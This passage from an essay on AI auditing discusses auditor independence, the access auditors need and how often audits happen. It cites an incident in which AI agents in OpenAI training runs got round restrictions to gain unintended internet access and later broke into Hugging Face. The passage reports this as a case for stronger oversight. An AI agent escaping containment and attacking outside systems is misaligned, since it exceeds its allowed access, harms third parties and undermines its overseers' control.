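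Leading American AI companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI supports two Californian bills, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a body of their own to write safety standards, according to thezvi.

A deadline for hiring auditors does little to determine what they will do. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy, and a company that dislikes one auditor's findings can look for another. Rules could reduce that pressure by having a public body choose the auditor, or by making it hard to dismiss one during an audit.

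An auditor's access matters just as much. An auditor who saw only policies could have confirmed in early September that OpenAI's training runs had no live internet access. To find the gap, the auditor would have needed permission to attack the restrictions, which is in effect what the agent did. HSE made much the same complaint about the auditors at Buncefield.

The timing of audits may be the hardest problem. In the July incident, the agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, about 45 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. An auditor visiting on one random day a year would have had about a 12% chance of arriving in that period, and would still have had to find the team that had noticed something odd.
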